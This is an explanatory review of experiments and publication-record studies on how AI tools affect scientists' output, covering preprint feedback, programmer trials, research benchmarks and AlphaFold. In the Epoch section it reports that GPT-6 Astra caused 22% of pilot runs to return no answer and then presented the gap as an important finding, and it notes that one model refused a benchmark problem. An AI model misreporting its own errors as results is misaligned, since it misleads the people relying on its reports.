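Random assignment is the best protection against selection effects. If a coin toss decides which scientists get an AI tool, both groups start with roughly the same talent and money, so a later difference between them probably comes from the tool. Researchers have run several such tests since 2024, and others have compared AI systems directly with human experts. Most of these tests cover one scientific task, such as revising a paper or choosing an experiment, and last between a few hours and a few months.

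### Feedback on 31,000 preprints

Well-connected scientists get feedback on their drafts from expert colleagues before publishing, but many others have nobody to ask. By far the largest test, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), examined whether a language model could provide this feedback. The researchers took papers posted on the preprint website arXiv in the first half of 2024 and randomly split them into two groups within each of 150 fields. Authors in one group received an email with a private link to AI-written comments on their paper, suggestions for a better title and a grammar check, while authors in the other group received nothing.

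Wang and colleagues then counted the revised versions that authors posted over the next month, excluding papers whose authors had already posted a new version before the comments arrived. Among the remaining 31,020 papers, those with AI feedback averaged 0.044 revisions and those without it averaged 0.039, a relative increase of 12.55%. That is one extra revision for every 200 papers, or about 80 from the 15,500 papers that received feedback.

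The estimated increases were largest among scientists with fewer advantages. Revisions rose by 20% among papers whose contacted authors all worked outside English-speaking countries, and by 26% among papers that cited relatively little earlier work. They rose by about 20% for less-cited authors and 19% for early-career authors. In the opposite groups, the effects were small and could have been zero. This pattern is consistent with some funders' hope that AI will widen access to science. It is weaker evidence than the main result, though, because a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another don't prove that the groups responded differently.

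Many authors probably never opened the email, so the effect on those who read the comments was presumably larger. But the comparison group received no email, so some authors may have revised only because a message reminded them of their paper. Wang and colleagues doubt that reminders explain the whole effect, because authors who got feedback made slightly more substantive changes and used AI a little more in their own writing over the following year. The difference in substantive changes could be due to chance, though, and an email about AI might lead people to try AI even if its comments weren't useful.

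Revising a paper is also different from making a discovery, because the experiment or proof behind a preprint is usually finished by the time it goes online. A new version might correct a serious error, but it might only add a reference. Wang and colleagues measured revisions and later AI use, but not whether the revised papers were more often right or more useful to other scientists. The experiment also took place when few scientists used AI as a regular part of their work. Authors can now get comments from a language model in a minute, so a similar email would probably change less.

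### Proposals written with and without AI

AI could matter more at the start of a project, when scientists decide what to do. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 one-page research proposals from 35 student teams, about half of which worked with AI. Each team proposed a way to answer an assigned question about machine learning or language processing, then revised its proposal a week later. Human reviewers scored both versions from 1 to 5.

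The AI-assisted proposals scored 0.04 points higher on average. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.31 to 0.40, which includes modest harm, no effect and modest benefit. The week of revision raised scores by 0.18 points across all the teams, so the sample was too small to rule out a benefit from AI twice that size.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that teams with and without AI worked on the same question in only one of the 20 cases, so differences in difficulty between questions could hide an effect of AI or create a false one. Chen and colleagues therefore call their result an association. AI-assisted proposals did somewhat better on novelty and soundness, and the others did somewhat better on feasibility, but all these differences could be due to chance.

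Chen and colleagues also asked language models to score the proposals. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an older model, came closest to the reviewers' scores overall, but it rated AI-assisted proposals 0.18 points higher for overall quality, while the reviewers saw almost no difference. It gave at least 4 out of 5 to 94% of the AI-assisted proposals and 76% of the others. A foundation that used such a model to sort applications might reward people for using AI.

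AI can also produce ideas and drafts faster than a team can judge them. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) watched three teams of four researchers try to produce a paper in 100 minutes. Observers logged 33 uses of AI and recorded no decision about whether to accept the output in 27 of them. One team banned AI from designing its experiment because it could not risk a mistake in the design. The exercise had no comparison group and a short deadline, so it shows only that checking can become a bottleneck, not how often it does.

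### Programmers who won't work without AI

AI slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask scientists how much time AI saves them.

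The slowdown finding is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals extended to 9% more time, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

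In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider even these figures unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. AI saves the most time on those tasks, so the true gain is probably larger than the measured one. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any single task had taken.

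Trials with scientists will face the same difficulty. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, and those who agree will differ from those who refuse.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 matched the eight-hour results of the Opus group after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because METR chose the task, participants could not hold back tasks that suited AI best. However, the pilot only compares a newer model with an older one, so it does not show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

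### Beating experts and failing at the job

Other tests directly compare AI systems with people. Many use tasks from AI research, which isn't AI for science in the usual sense, but its experiments run entirely on computers and are easy to repeat under identical conditions.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure part of what researchers call taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. They wrote eight AI research problems, such as selecting the best training data for a language model. In each attempt, a person or an AI system proposed experiments, and the same coding agent ran them for up to 40 hours on a single GPU. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best of their attempts became the standard.

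The comparison measured how much computing each side needed to reach the same score, so an AI that needed 20 hours when the expert needed 40 was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on average, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert, including salary. The interval is wide because there were only eight problems and results varied greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one problem, so its figure is based on the other seven.

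A few weeks later, Epoch AI reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. It gave six models tasks from its employees' work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the output by hand against the requirements it sets for staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard on any task, not even Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI ability.

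In an earlier round, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why that still counts as failure. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. An employer could not use that report until somebody noticed the error, and noticing it takes much of the skill needed to do the work.

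Epoch's result also reflects which tasks are left in the test. Its staff removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and they now partly automate that work. If testers drop each task once AI masters it, the test will always consist of tasks the models fail.

Both results can hold because the tests reward different abilities. In TasteVal, a program scores each attempt, usually within ten minutes. The AI can try an idea and drop it if the score is poor, so a bad experiment wastes only some computing time. Epoch's tasks provide no such score, so the AI has to judge for itself whether a chart is clear or a result is real, and one serious mistake can spoil the rest of the work. An AI can therefore reach a given score more efficiently than an expert and still produce work that an employer would reject.

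Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation. On four of the problems, they hid the scoring from Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison also put the AI at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their scores.

The AI systems were also much better at using known ideas than at inventing new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions, and it found no component that was missing from the existing literature. The experts invented nothing either and, like the better AI systems, mostly combined published methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which AI agents had to find an improvement comparable to one that human researchers had recently published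 and the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This was an early version of the test, based on a single published method.

In terms of Agrawal and colleagues' model, TasteVal is evidence that AI can already choose better experiments when success is easy to measure. Most sciences, including biology, don't give such quick feedback. This is a reason for donors to pay for blind contests such as OpenADMET's, which give AI systems a target that can be measured sooner, provided that a good contest score predicts success with patients.

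### Beginners in a wet lab

Few randomised trials have tested whether AI helps with physical laboratory work. In one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks. The share who finished did not differ significantly between those with language models (5.2%) and those with only the internet (6.6%).

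Those percentages represent four people and five people, so the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Most participants were undergraduates using models that are now well over a year old, so the result is weak evidence about trained scientists today. Still, it fits the economists' argument that physical work is harder to speed up than reading or analysis. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

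### The study that seemed to settle the question

For about six months, funders appeared to have a direct measurement of how much AI speeds up discovery. In November 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that gave 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for designing materials, team by team and in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

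*Nature* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the paper. David Autor and Daron Acemoglu, two of MIT's best-known economists, praised it, and Acemoglu had won a Nobel prize a month earlier. Researchers writing about AI and science soon discussed it widely, although it had not yet appeared in a journal.

The paper was appealing because it described a random roll-out among working scientists at a real company, which removed selection effects, and because it counted discoveries where other studies counted papers or hours. The pattern of the numbers was also believable, since the reported gains shrank from material to patent to product, as they would if later steps were bottlenecks.

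In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the paper's data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Autor and Acemoglu, who had taken concerns about the paper to the university, said that nobody should rely on its findings. They said they were speaking publicly because the paper was already influencing forecasts of AI's effect on science. Privacy rules kept MIT from publishing its review, so outsiders don't know exactly what went wrong. The paper never named the company, which made it almost impossible for readers to check the data.

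AI may well help materials scientists find more compounds, but this paper is not evidence that it does or doesn't. Any forecast that used the 44% figure needs another basis.

### What a trial of discoveries would take

Excluding that paper, none of the experiments above counted discoveries. Publication records cover many more scientists over much longer periods, but they are subject to selection effects that controlled experiments avoid.

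Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026) registered a longer, two-year trial, *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, due to end in June 2028. They plan to give 64 economists, mainly doctoral students and women early in their careers, a specialised AI tool that comments on their papers, while another 64 get feedback from a general-purpose AI. They will count papers submitted and published, and ask about job satisfaction. Because both groups will use AI, the trial can compare the two kinds of help but can't measure the effect of having AI rather than none. The investigators calculate that 128 people are enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but that detecting a small one would require 786.

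Huang, Long and Pi (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, planned a much shorter test in which about 400 students would write research proposals in two hours or less, some with AI and some without. They scheduled it for the last months of 2025, and its trial registry entry lists no results.

A trial that counted discoveries would need many laboratories, because discoveries are rare and partly a matter of luck. Suppose a typical laboratory makes one discovery a year that others can check and use, and AI raises that by 20%. Over two years, the average laboratory would make 2 discoveries without AI and 2.4 with it. Under the usual statistical standards, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if each group contained

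7.85 × (2 + 2.4) ÷ (2.4 − 2)² ≈ 216 laboratories,

or about 430 in total. If AI raised discoveries by only 10%, the trial would need about 1,650. Both numbers are optimistic, because they assume that all laboratories are equally productive apart from luck.

Foundations are in a good position to run such a trial. They usually have more good applicants than they can support, so they could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners with the losers for several years. Anthropic's offer of 10,000 free subscriptions is easily large enough, but the losers could buy their own or use a rival product, so the two groups would end up working in much the same way. A lottery would work better for help that laboratories can't easily buy, such as large amounts of computing, an engineer's time or access to a robotic laboratory. Google.org's latest round, with 17 winners, is far too small, so several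 foundations would have to pool their applicants and agree beforehand on what counts as a discovery.

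## Do scientists who use AI publish more, better or narrower work?

Such a lottery would take years to produce results, so researchers have used publication records to compare scientists who use AI with those who don't. Few authors state how much AI contributed to a paper, so researchers must first guess this from the text.

### How to find AI in a publication record

One approach is to identify papers that use AI as a research method. The largest study of this kind, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model on papers from AI journals and conferences to recognise AI methods from a title and abstract. Experts then labelled a sample by hand,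 and the model scored 0.875 out of 1 against their labels. It classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

The other approach is to look for prose that a language model helped write. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) had an OpenAI model rewrite abstracts from before the release of ChatGPT, then compared word frequencies in the two versions. They counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if its word use was closer to the rewrites than to the originals.

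The two approaches count different people as AI users. The first counts a biologist who trains a neural network to classify tumours but writes her own prose, and the second counts a colleague who only asks ChatGPT to polish his English. Both miss scientists who use AI to plan experiments or write analysis code and don't mention it. Those scientists end up in the comparison group, which probably makes AI users and non-users look more alike than they are.

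Tools that detect AI-written text can also become less reliable as new models come out. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested detectors on abstracts that newer models had rewritten. The detectors worked on some new versions and failed on others, depending largely on how much the models' vocabulary had changed. A falling share of flagged abstracts could therefore mean that scientists are using AI less or that they have switched to a newer model.

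### More papers

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't and receive 4.84 times as many citations. They also become research team leaders, judged by when they first appear as last author on a paper, after about 7.3 years instead of 8.7.

Selection effects could produce much of this gap, partly through simple arithmetic. Hao and colleagues count a scientist as an AI user if he or she has published an AI paper, and people who write more papers have more chances to publish one. Suppose 0.75% of papers use AI, purely at random, and AI makes no difference to anyone's output. A scientist with 2 papers then has a 1.5% chance of counting as an AI user, and a scientist with 20 papers has a 14% chance. If half of all scientists write 2 papers and half write 20, the AI users will have published about 1.8 times as many papers, on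 average, as everyone else.

The supplement to the study has a much better comparison. Hao and colleagues matched 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with scientists who had similar early records but never used AI. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers a year and receiving 24.45% more citations. For someone who writes five papers a year, that is about one extra paper every two years, whereas the headline figure of 3.02 times would mean about ten extra papers every year.

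Even the smaller gap may overstate AI's effect. Two scientists with the same record after three years can still differ in ambition, funding or choice of subject. The comparison group also excludes anyone who adopted AI later, and the most productive scientists were the most likely to adopt it at some point. Hao and colleagues argue that AI itself contributes to the advantage, but say they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage".

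Kusumegi and colleagues studied the use of language models by following the same people over time. They collected 2.1 million preprints from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences), and tracked 168,553 authors from 2022 to mid-2024. They dated each author's adoption of AI to the first month with an abstract flagged for AI use, then used difference-in-differences to compare adopters with authors who never had a flagged abstract. After adoption, authors posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN.

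The estimated gains were largest for people who probably find writing in English hardest. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers, depending on the website, compared with 24% to 46% more for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. The randomised test of AI feedback on preprints found a similar pattern.

However, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) point out in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the dating rule can create an apparent rise in output where none exists. Suppose an author posts one paper a month on average, and a faulty detector flags 30% of papers at random. The months before the first flag average only 0.7 papers, because by definition they contain no flagged ones. Later months have no such restriction and average one paper, so output seems to jump from 0.7 to 1,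 or 43%, at the moment of "adoption".

Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis and found a rise in output of about 43%. They then replaced the AI detector with meaningless rules. Flagging papers at random gave a rise of about 35%, and flagging any abstract that contained the word "data", "paper" or "find" gave a rise of about 45%. The real detector still gave a rise of about 12% when they ran it on papers from before ChatGPT existed.

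Kusumegi's team replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) that the distortion is real but limited, and that the tests with meaningless rules also pick up part of the true effect. They estimated the gain with four other designs that the dating rule cannot distort. All four showed higher output after adoption, and none showed a rise in data from before ChatGPT. So language models probably did help authors post more, but the 36% to 60% range is not a reliable measure of how much. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes another estimate, of 15% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, also based on inferring AI use from the text.

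Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, counted arXiv submissions in each field instead of using AI-text detectors. From January 2022 to November 2025, the number of papers outside computer science grew by 8.1% a year, close to arXiv's long-run rate. The release of ChatGPT during that period had no visible effect on the total. If a fifth of authors had adopted a language model and each had posted 36% more papers, the total would have risen by about 7% on top of the usual growth. The counts give little support to a gain that large, at least on arXiv.

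Submissions outside computer science then broke from their earlier trend, running 17% above it between December 2025 and September 2026. The break came two to four months after AI companies released agents that can work for long periods without supervision. In mathematics, monthly submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later.

The pattern across fields fits the economists' argument about bottlenecks. The number of papers grew fastest in fields where a scientist can do the whole project at a desk. Particle physics is a good test, because its theorists and experimenters share the same conferences and funders. Annual growth in theory papers rose from 4.3% to 21.6%, while growth in experimental papers slowed from 13.8% to 10.6%. Contaldi does not identify which papers used AI, so he cannot show that it caused the change, but he knows of no other event that would affect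 formal subjects in this way.

For his own paper, Claude collected the data, ran the statistics and wrote the first draft under his direction in about 3.75 hours. He estimates that the same analysis would normally take at least a working week.

Most of the extra papers come from more people posting rather than a few people posting in bulk. In mathematics, the rise in the number of authors accounts for two-thirds of the growth. More authors are also working alone. Between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, single-author papers rose by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed-matter physics. In quantitative biology they rose by 44%, even though the field's total output fell.

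Hao and colleagues saw something similar in the older data, where teams that used AI averaged 2.0 junior members and other teams averaged 2.9. If senior scientists are giving AI the work that students used to do, a donor who funds early-career posts is paying for training that laboratories may be starting to skip. Contaldi's records don't include career stage, so he can't tell whether this is happening.

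### Better papers

A count of papers depends on how scientists divide up their results. A laboratory that makes four findings a year can publish them as four papers or split them into six, which raises its paper count by 50% without adding any knowledge. Each paper used to take weeks to write, which gave scientists a reason to combine results. Language models have removed much of that work.

AI tools have also made complex writing a less reliable sign of a paper's quality. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract's writing from the length of its words and sentences, then checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in 28,000 reviewers' reports on 7,243 submissions to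 a leading machine-learning conference, so it does not depend on which papers were published by the cutoff date.

A likely explanation is that writing well about a difficult subject used to require understanding it. Language models now let anyone produce fluent, elaborate prose, and authors with weak results have the most to gain from it. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers who can no longer use prose as a clue to quality may rely more on an author's reputation and university, which would hurt the outsiders whom language models help with their English.

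A few errors, such as invented references, are easy to spot. The Next Web reports that one paper in 277 contained at least one in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Since 2026, authors who submit unchecked AI output to arXiv have risked a one-year suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). But well-written papers with dull results break no rules, and someone still has to read them. Mathematicians now face about 270 new arXiv papers a day, up from about 130 a day one year earlier.

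In October arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month, after complaining of thin and machine-written papers. Contaldi expects the limit to make little difference, because most of the new authors post only one or two. By 23 October arXiv had already received more papers than in all of October 2025. Contaldi concludes that nobody should compare publication counts from before and after late 2025 in the affected fields. A foundation that gave scientists AI in 2026 and then counted their papers would therefore see a rise whether or not its gift had helped.

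Citations are a slightly better measure of quality than paper counts, since another scientist has to choose to mention the work. AI papers receive 98.7% more citations a year than other papers, and they are more common in leading journals. However, citations measure attention, and AI has attracted a lot of it. To check whether the extra citations came only from the usual excitement about a new technology, Hao and colleagues looked at nanotechnology. Its papers also drew extra citations at first, but that advantage eventually disappeared, while AI's has lasted for decades.

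However, AI papers have lower "disruption" scores, which means that later authors who cite an AI paper tend to also cite the earlier work it built on. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that AI papers mostly develop existing fields. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which covers 46 fields from 1960 to 2024, found higher retraction rates in some areas of AI-based research, and citation counts that seemed higher than the work deserved.

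### Narrower science

The finding from Hao and colleagues that has worried people most is that AI papers cover 4.63% less ground than other papers. They call the measure "knowledge extent". A program turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map, so papers on similar subjects lie close together. Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a discipline, found the centre of the group, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

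knowledge extent = distance from the centre of the group to its most distant paper.

They did this 1,000 times each for AI papers and other papers. The typical extent was smaller for AI papers in all six disciplines, and in more than 70% of over 200 smaller fields. Because extent depends on a single outlying paper in each sample, they also calculated how evenly the papers were spread across the map. AI papers were more tightly clustered by this measure too.

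Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", but their measurement doesn't establish this. The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not a fall over time, and science as a whole may cover as many topics as ever. Even if papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics, the overall range shrinks only if they replace work on other topics.

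The same question applies to AI papers. If a scientist writes one in addition to her other work, science covers at least as much ground as before, but if she writes it instead of a paper on a subject with little data, science becomes narrower. Measuring knowledge extent can't show which has happened. Papers that share any one method would probably also look narrow beside all the rest, so a fairer test would compare AI papers with papers that use another single method, such as X-ray crystallography. AlphaFold allows a better test of change over time, because everyone got access to it at once.

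The study has stronger evidence on where AI papers cluster. Hao and colleagues compared 1,883 topics and found that AI use was almost unrelated to how often scientists had cited a topic before or how much funders favoured it. AI use was more common in topics with abundant data, and the strength of this link rose from 0.24 in the early machine-learning period to 0.43 since 2023, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers measured abundance by how often papers on a topic used words such as "data" and "dataset". AI papers use those words a lot, so part of the link may come from the measure itself.

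Even so, the result is consistent with AI systems' need for data. If scientists who use AI choose topics with plenty of data, a foundation could draw some of them to a neglected disease by paying for data on it.

Hao and colleagues also report that AI papers lead to 22% less "engagement" between scientists. They measured this by taking all the papers that cite the same earlier paper and counting how often those papers cite one another. Ten such papers could contain at most 45 citations among themselves, so nine citations would give a score of 20%. They interpret low scores as a sign that scientists follow up on a popular AI paper without building on each other's work, and so sometimes duplicate it.

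A less worrying explanation is also possible. A cancer researcher, a geologist and a chemist who all cite the same image-recognition method have no reason to cite one another. This fits the study's finding that papers citing an AI paper cover 3.46% more ground than papers citing other work, so each AI paper reaches a slightly wider audience even though AI papers as a group are more alike. The study also found that broader fields had neither more citations nor higher disruption scores than narrow ones, so the harm from a few per cent of narrowing is still debatable.

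Most of this evidence comes from older technology. Two of the most common methods in the data are support vector machines, which sort examples into categories, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old. Hao and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 4.8 million papers published since 2023 and got similar results, which they call preliminary. The data end in early 2025, before the AI agents that seem to have changed arXiv. More general tools may not have the same effect. In the models described in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, research narrows at first but becomes more exploratory once AI is capable enough.

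Some evidence suggests that language models widen what scientists read. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues used records of 246 million visits and downloads to compare people who reached arXiv from Bing with people who came from Google, before and after the change. Afterwards, Bing users opened books at a 26.3% higher rate and read slightly newer papers with fewer citations. This comparison is more convincing than the one on output because Microsoft chose the date, and scientists' productivity had no influence on it. But the chatbot may have attracted new users to Bing who already had wider interests.

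Scientists' reference lists changed in the same direction after they adopted language models. They were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had 2.34% fewer citations. These shifts are small, and the estimates rely on the same dating rule that Renault and colleagues criticised. Scientists who read more widely also don't necessarily choose less familiar questions.

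### Can AI papers be both narrow and original?

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, June 2026) seems to contradict the narrowing result. It compared 697,551 AI papers from 2004 to 2024 with 430,165 others and found that the AI papers were more creative.

They define a creative paper as one that is both new and useful. They measure usefulness by citations and newness in two ways. A paper's combinations are new if it cites journals that scientists rarely cite together, and its ideas are new if its title or abstract introduces a phrase that another paper later uses. A paper's creativity score is the average of its percentile ranks for newness and citations.

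Ding and colleagues say in their summary that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. Their detailed estimates range from 4.8 to 11.6 points, depending on the type of novelty and whether they count citations over three years or ten. They adjust for field, year, number of authors and length of the reference list.

The results varied widely with how scientists used AI. About half of the AI papers applied an existing system to a problem. Over three years, these papers were 12.6 percentage points more likely than non-AI papers to reach the top tenth for unusual combinations, but only 3.3 points more likely to do so for new phrases. About four in ten adapted an AI system to the needs of a field, and they gained about 10 points on both measures. The rest developed AI methods.

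Ding and colleagues admit that the advantage in combinations may be "partly (perhaps even largely) mechanical". A paper that applies image recognition to cells has to cite both computer science and biology, and journals in those subjects rarely appear together, so the paper gets a high score for novelty even if the biology is routine. When Ding and colleagues left out computer-science papers, simple applications of AI no longer beat adaptations, even on combinations.

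The findings of Ding and colleagues mostly don't conflict with those of Hao and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. Ding and colleagues measure how unusual the ingredients of each paper are, while Hao and colleagues measure how far apart the papers lie from one another. If a thousand biologists each apply the same image-recognition system to cells, every paper may contain an unusual mix of references, while the papers together cover a small area. The samples also differ, because Hao and colleagues left out computer science and Ding and colleagues included it.

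The studies disagree about whether AI opens up new subjects. Hao and colleagues think that AI mainly automates established fields. That fits papers that apply an existing system, which seldom introduce new ideas. It fits papers that adapt a system less well, since they were 10.2 percentage points more likely than non-AI papers to introduce a phrase that other scientists went on to use. This is weak evidence of new fields, because a new phrase may just rename something familiar, but it suggests that donors should be wary of treating all AI research alike. A grant to adapt a tool with subject experts seems more likely to produce new ideas than a subscription to a finished tool.

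### Grant proposals

If AI affects which questions scientists study, the change may appear sooner in proposals than in papers. For *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained confidential proposals from two large American universities, including the rejected ones, which researchers almost never see. About 4,100 had gone to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports most other sciences. They also analysed the public summaries of 131,000 funded projects.

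They estimated how much of each summary a language model had written, using the same word-frequency method as Kusumegi and colleagues. They measured a proposal's distinctiveness as its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, on the same kind of map that Hao and colleagues used. They then compared each scientist's proposals with one another, so permanent differences in talent or reputation could not affect the result.

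Proposals that used AI more heavily were less distinctive at both the NSF and the NIH. Projects at the 75th percentile of AI use ranked about 5 places out of 100 lower in distinctiveness than those at the 25th percentile among NSF awards, and about 4 places lower among NIH awards. The heavier users were also about 4 percentage points more likely to win NIH funding, but AI use had no clear link to success at the NSF.

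Funded NIH projects with heavier AI use produced about 5% more papers, but no more highly cited ones. NSF projects showed no clear difference in the number of papers. These figures cover only the first year or two of each grant, so they may miss important later results. Still, 5% is far below the gains of 36% or more in the preprint study. Qian and colleagues suggest that AI has so far sped up writing much more than the research itself, since a funded project still has to collect data and run experiments.

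Polished wording does not seem to explain the loss of distinctiveness. When Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite summaries from 2021, before ChatGPT, the summaries' positions on the map barely moved. The later proposals therefore seem to differ in substance. AI might steer scientists towards ideas that resemble previously funded projects, since models learn from published text that includes descriptions of them. But scientists may also use AI only for their safer, more routine proposals and write the adventurous ones themselves. Comparing proposals by the same scientist can't rule that out, because the choice can change from one proposal to the next. Qian and colleagues do not claim to have found a cause.

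The result should concern foundations that hope to support work governments overlook. Applicants who use AI to write NIH proposals will use it for foundation proposals too, and if it pulls their ideas towards what already wins funding, foundations will receive more proposals that a federal agency would have funded anyway. A foundation could measure this by placing its own applications on such a map next to recent federal awards. In July 2025 the NIH announced that it would no longer treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work, but most of the proposals in the study predate the announcement.

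## What changed in biology after AlphaFold?

Biologists had no control over when AlphaFold arrived, whereas the scientists in publication records chose when to start using AI. On 22 July 2021, Google DeepMind put about 365,000 predicted protein structures online, covering almost every human protein, and released the code. It added another 560,000 that December. By July 2022, the free database held more than 200 million predictions, one for nearly every known protein.

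Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, argue that AlphaFold is an unusually good test of how AI affects a science. AlphaFold2's leap in accuracy in 2020 left some experts "in shock", so few laboratories can have planned for it. The predictions were free, so laboratories could get them whatever their budget. AlphaFold also does one job, so its effects are easier to trace than those of ChatGPT, which helps a little with almost everything.

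### Experiments went on

The rate at which laboratories deposited experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank did not fall after AlphaFold's release in July 2021, even though experiments are slow and expensive and predictions are free. Hill and Stein found this by counting 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, excluding near-duplicates and Covid proteins. The number of papers reporting new structures did not fall either, even in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects.

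Some of this may be habit. Hill and Stein point out that structural biologists, many of them with tenure, may prefer to keep doing what they spent years learning to do. But there are scientific reasons too. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with about 100 experimental structures and estimated that AlphaFold had misplaced about 10% of the amino acids with the highest confidence scores. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while a drug designer needs the shape the protein takes with a particular molecule attached.

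Experimenters may have switched to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, so predictions could be replacing some experiments without affecting the total. AlphaFold gives each prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the average score for proteins whose structures laboratories solved fell by only one point. In a separate working paper, Jerry Qian found a clearer shift within narrow classes of protein, where structural biologists moved away from those with scores above 90.

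The larger change was in how laboratories do the experiments. About three-quarters of the structures came from X-ray crystallography, in which scientists grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and infer the protein's shape from how the X-rays scatter. Starting from a roughly correct shape, a technique called molecular replacement, makes that inference much easier. Before AlphaFold, the starting shape nearly always came from a similar protein that had already been solved, usually one that shared at least 30% of the sequence. AlphaFold can provide a starting shape for almost any protein.

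Among proteins with no similar structure in the archive, the share that scientists solved by molecular replacement rose by 21 percentage points, from just under 50%. Among those with very close relatives, the share rose by only five to seven points, because more than 90% of those projects had already used the method. By early 2024, over half of the molecular-replacement projects on proteins without a close relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of the rest.

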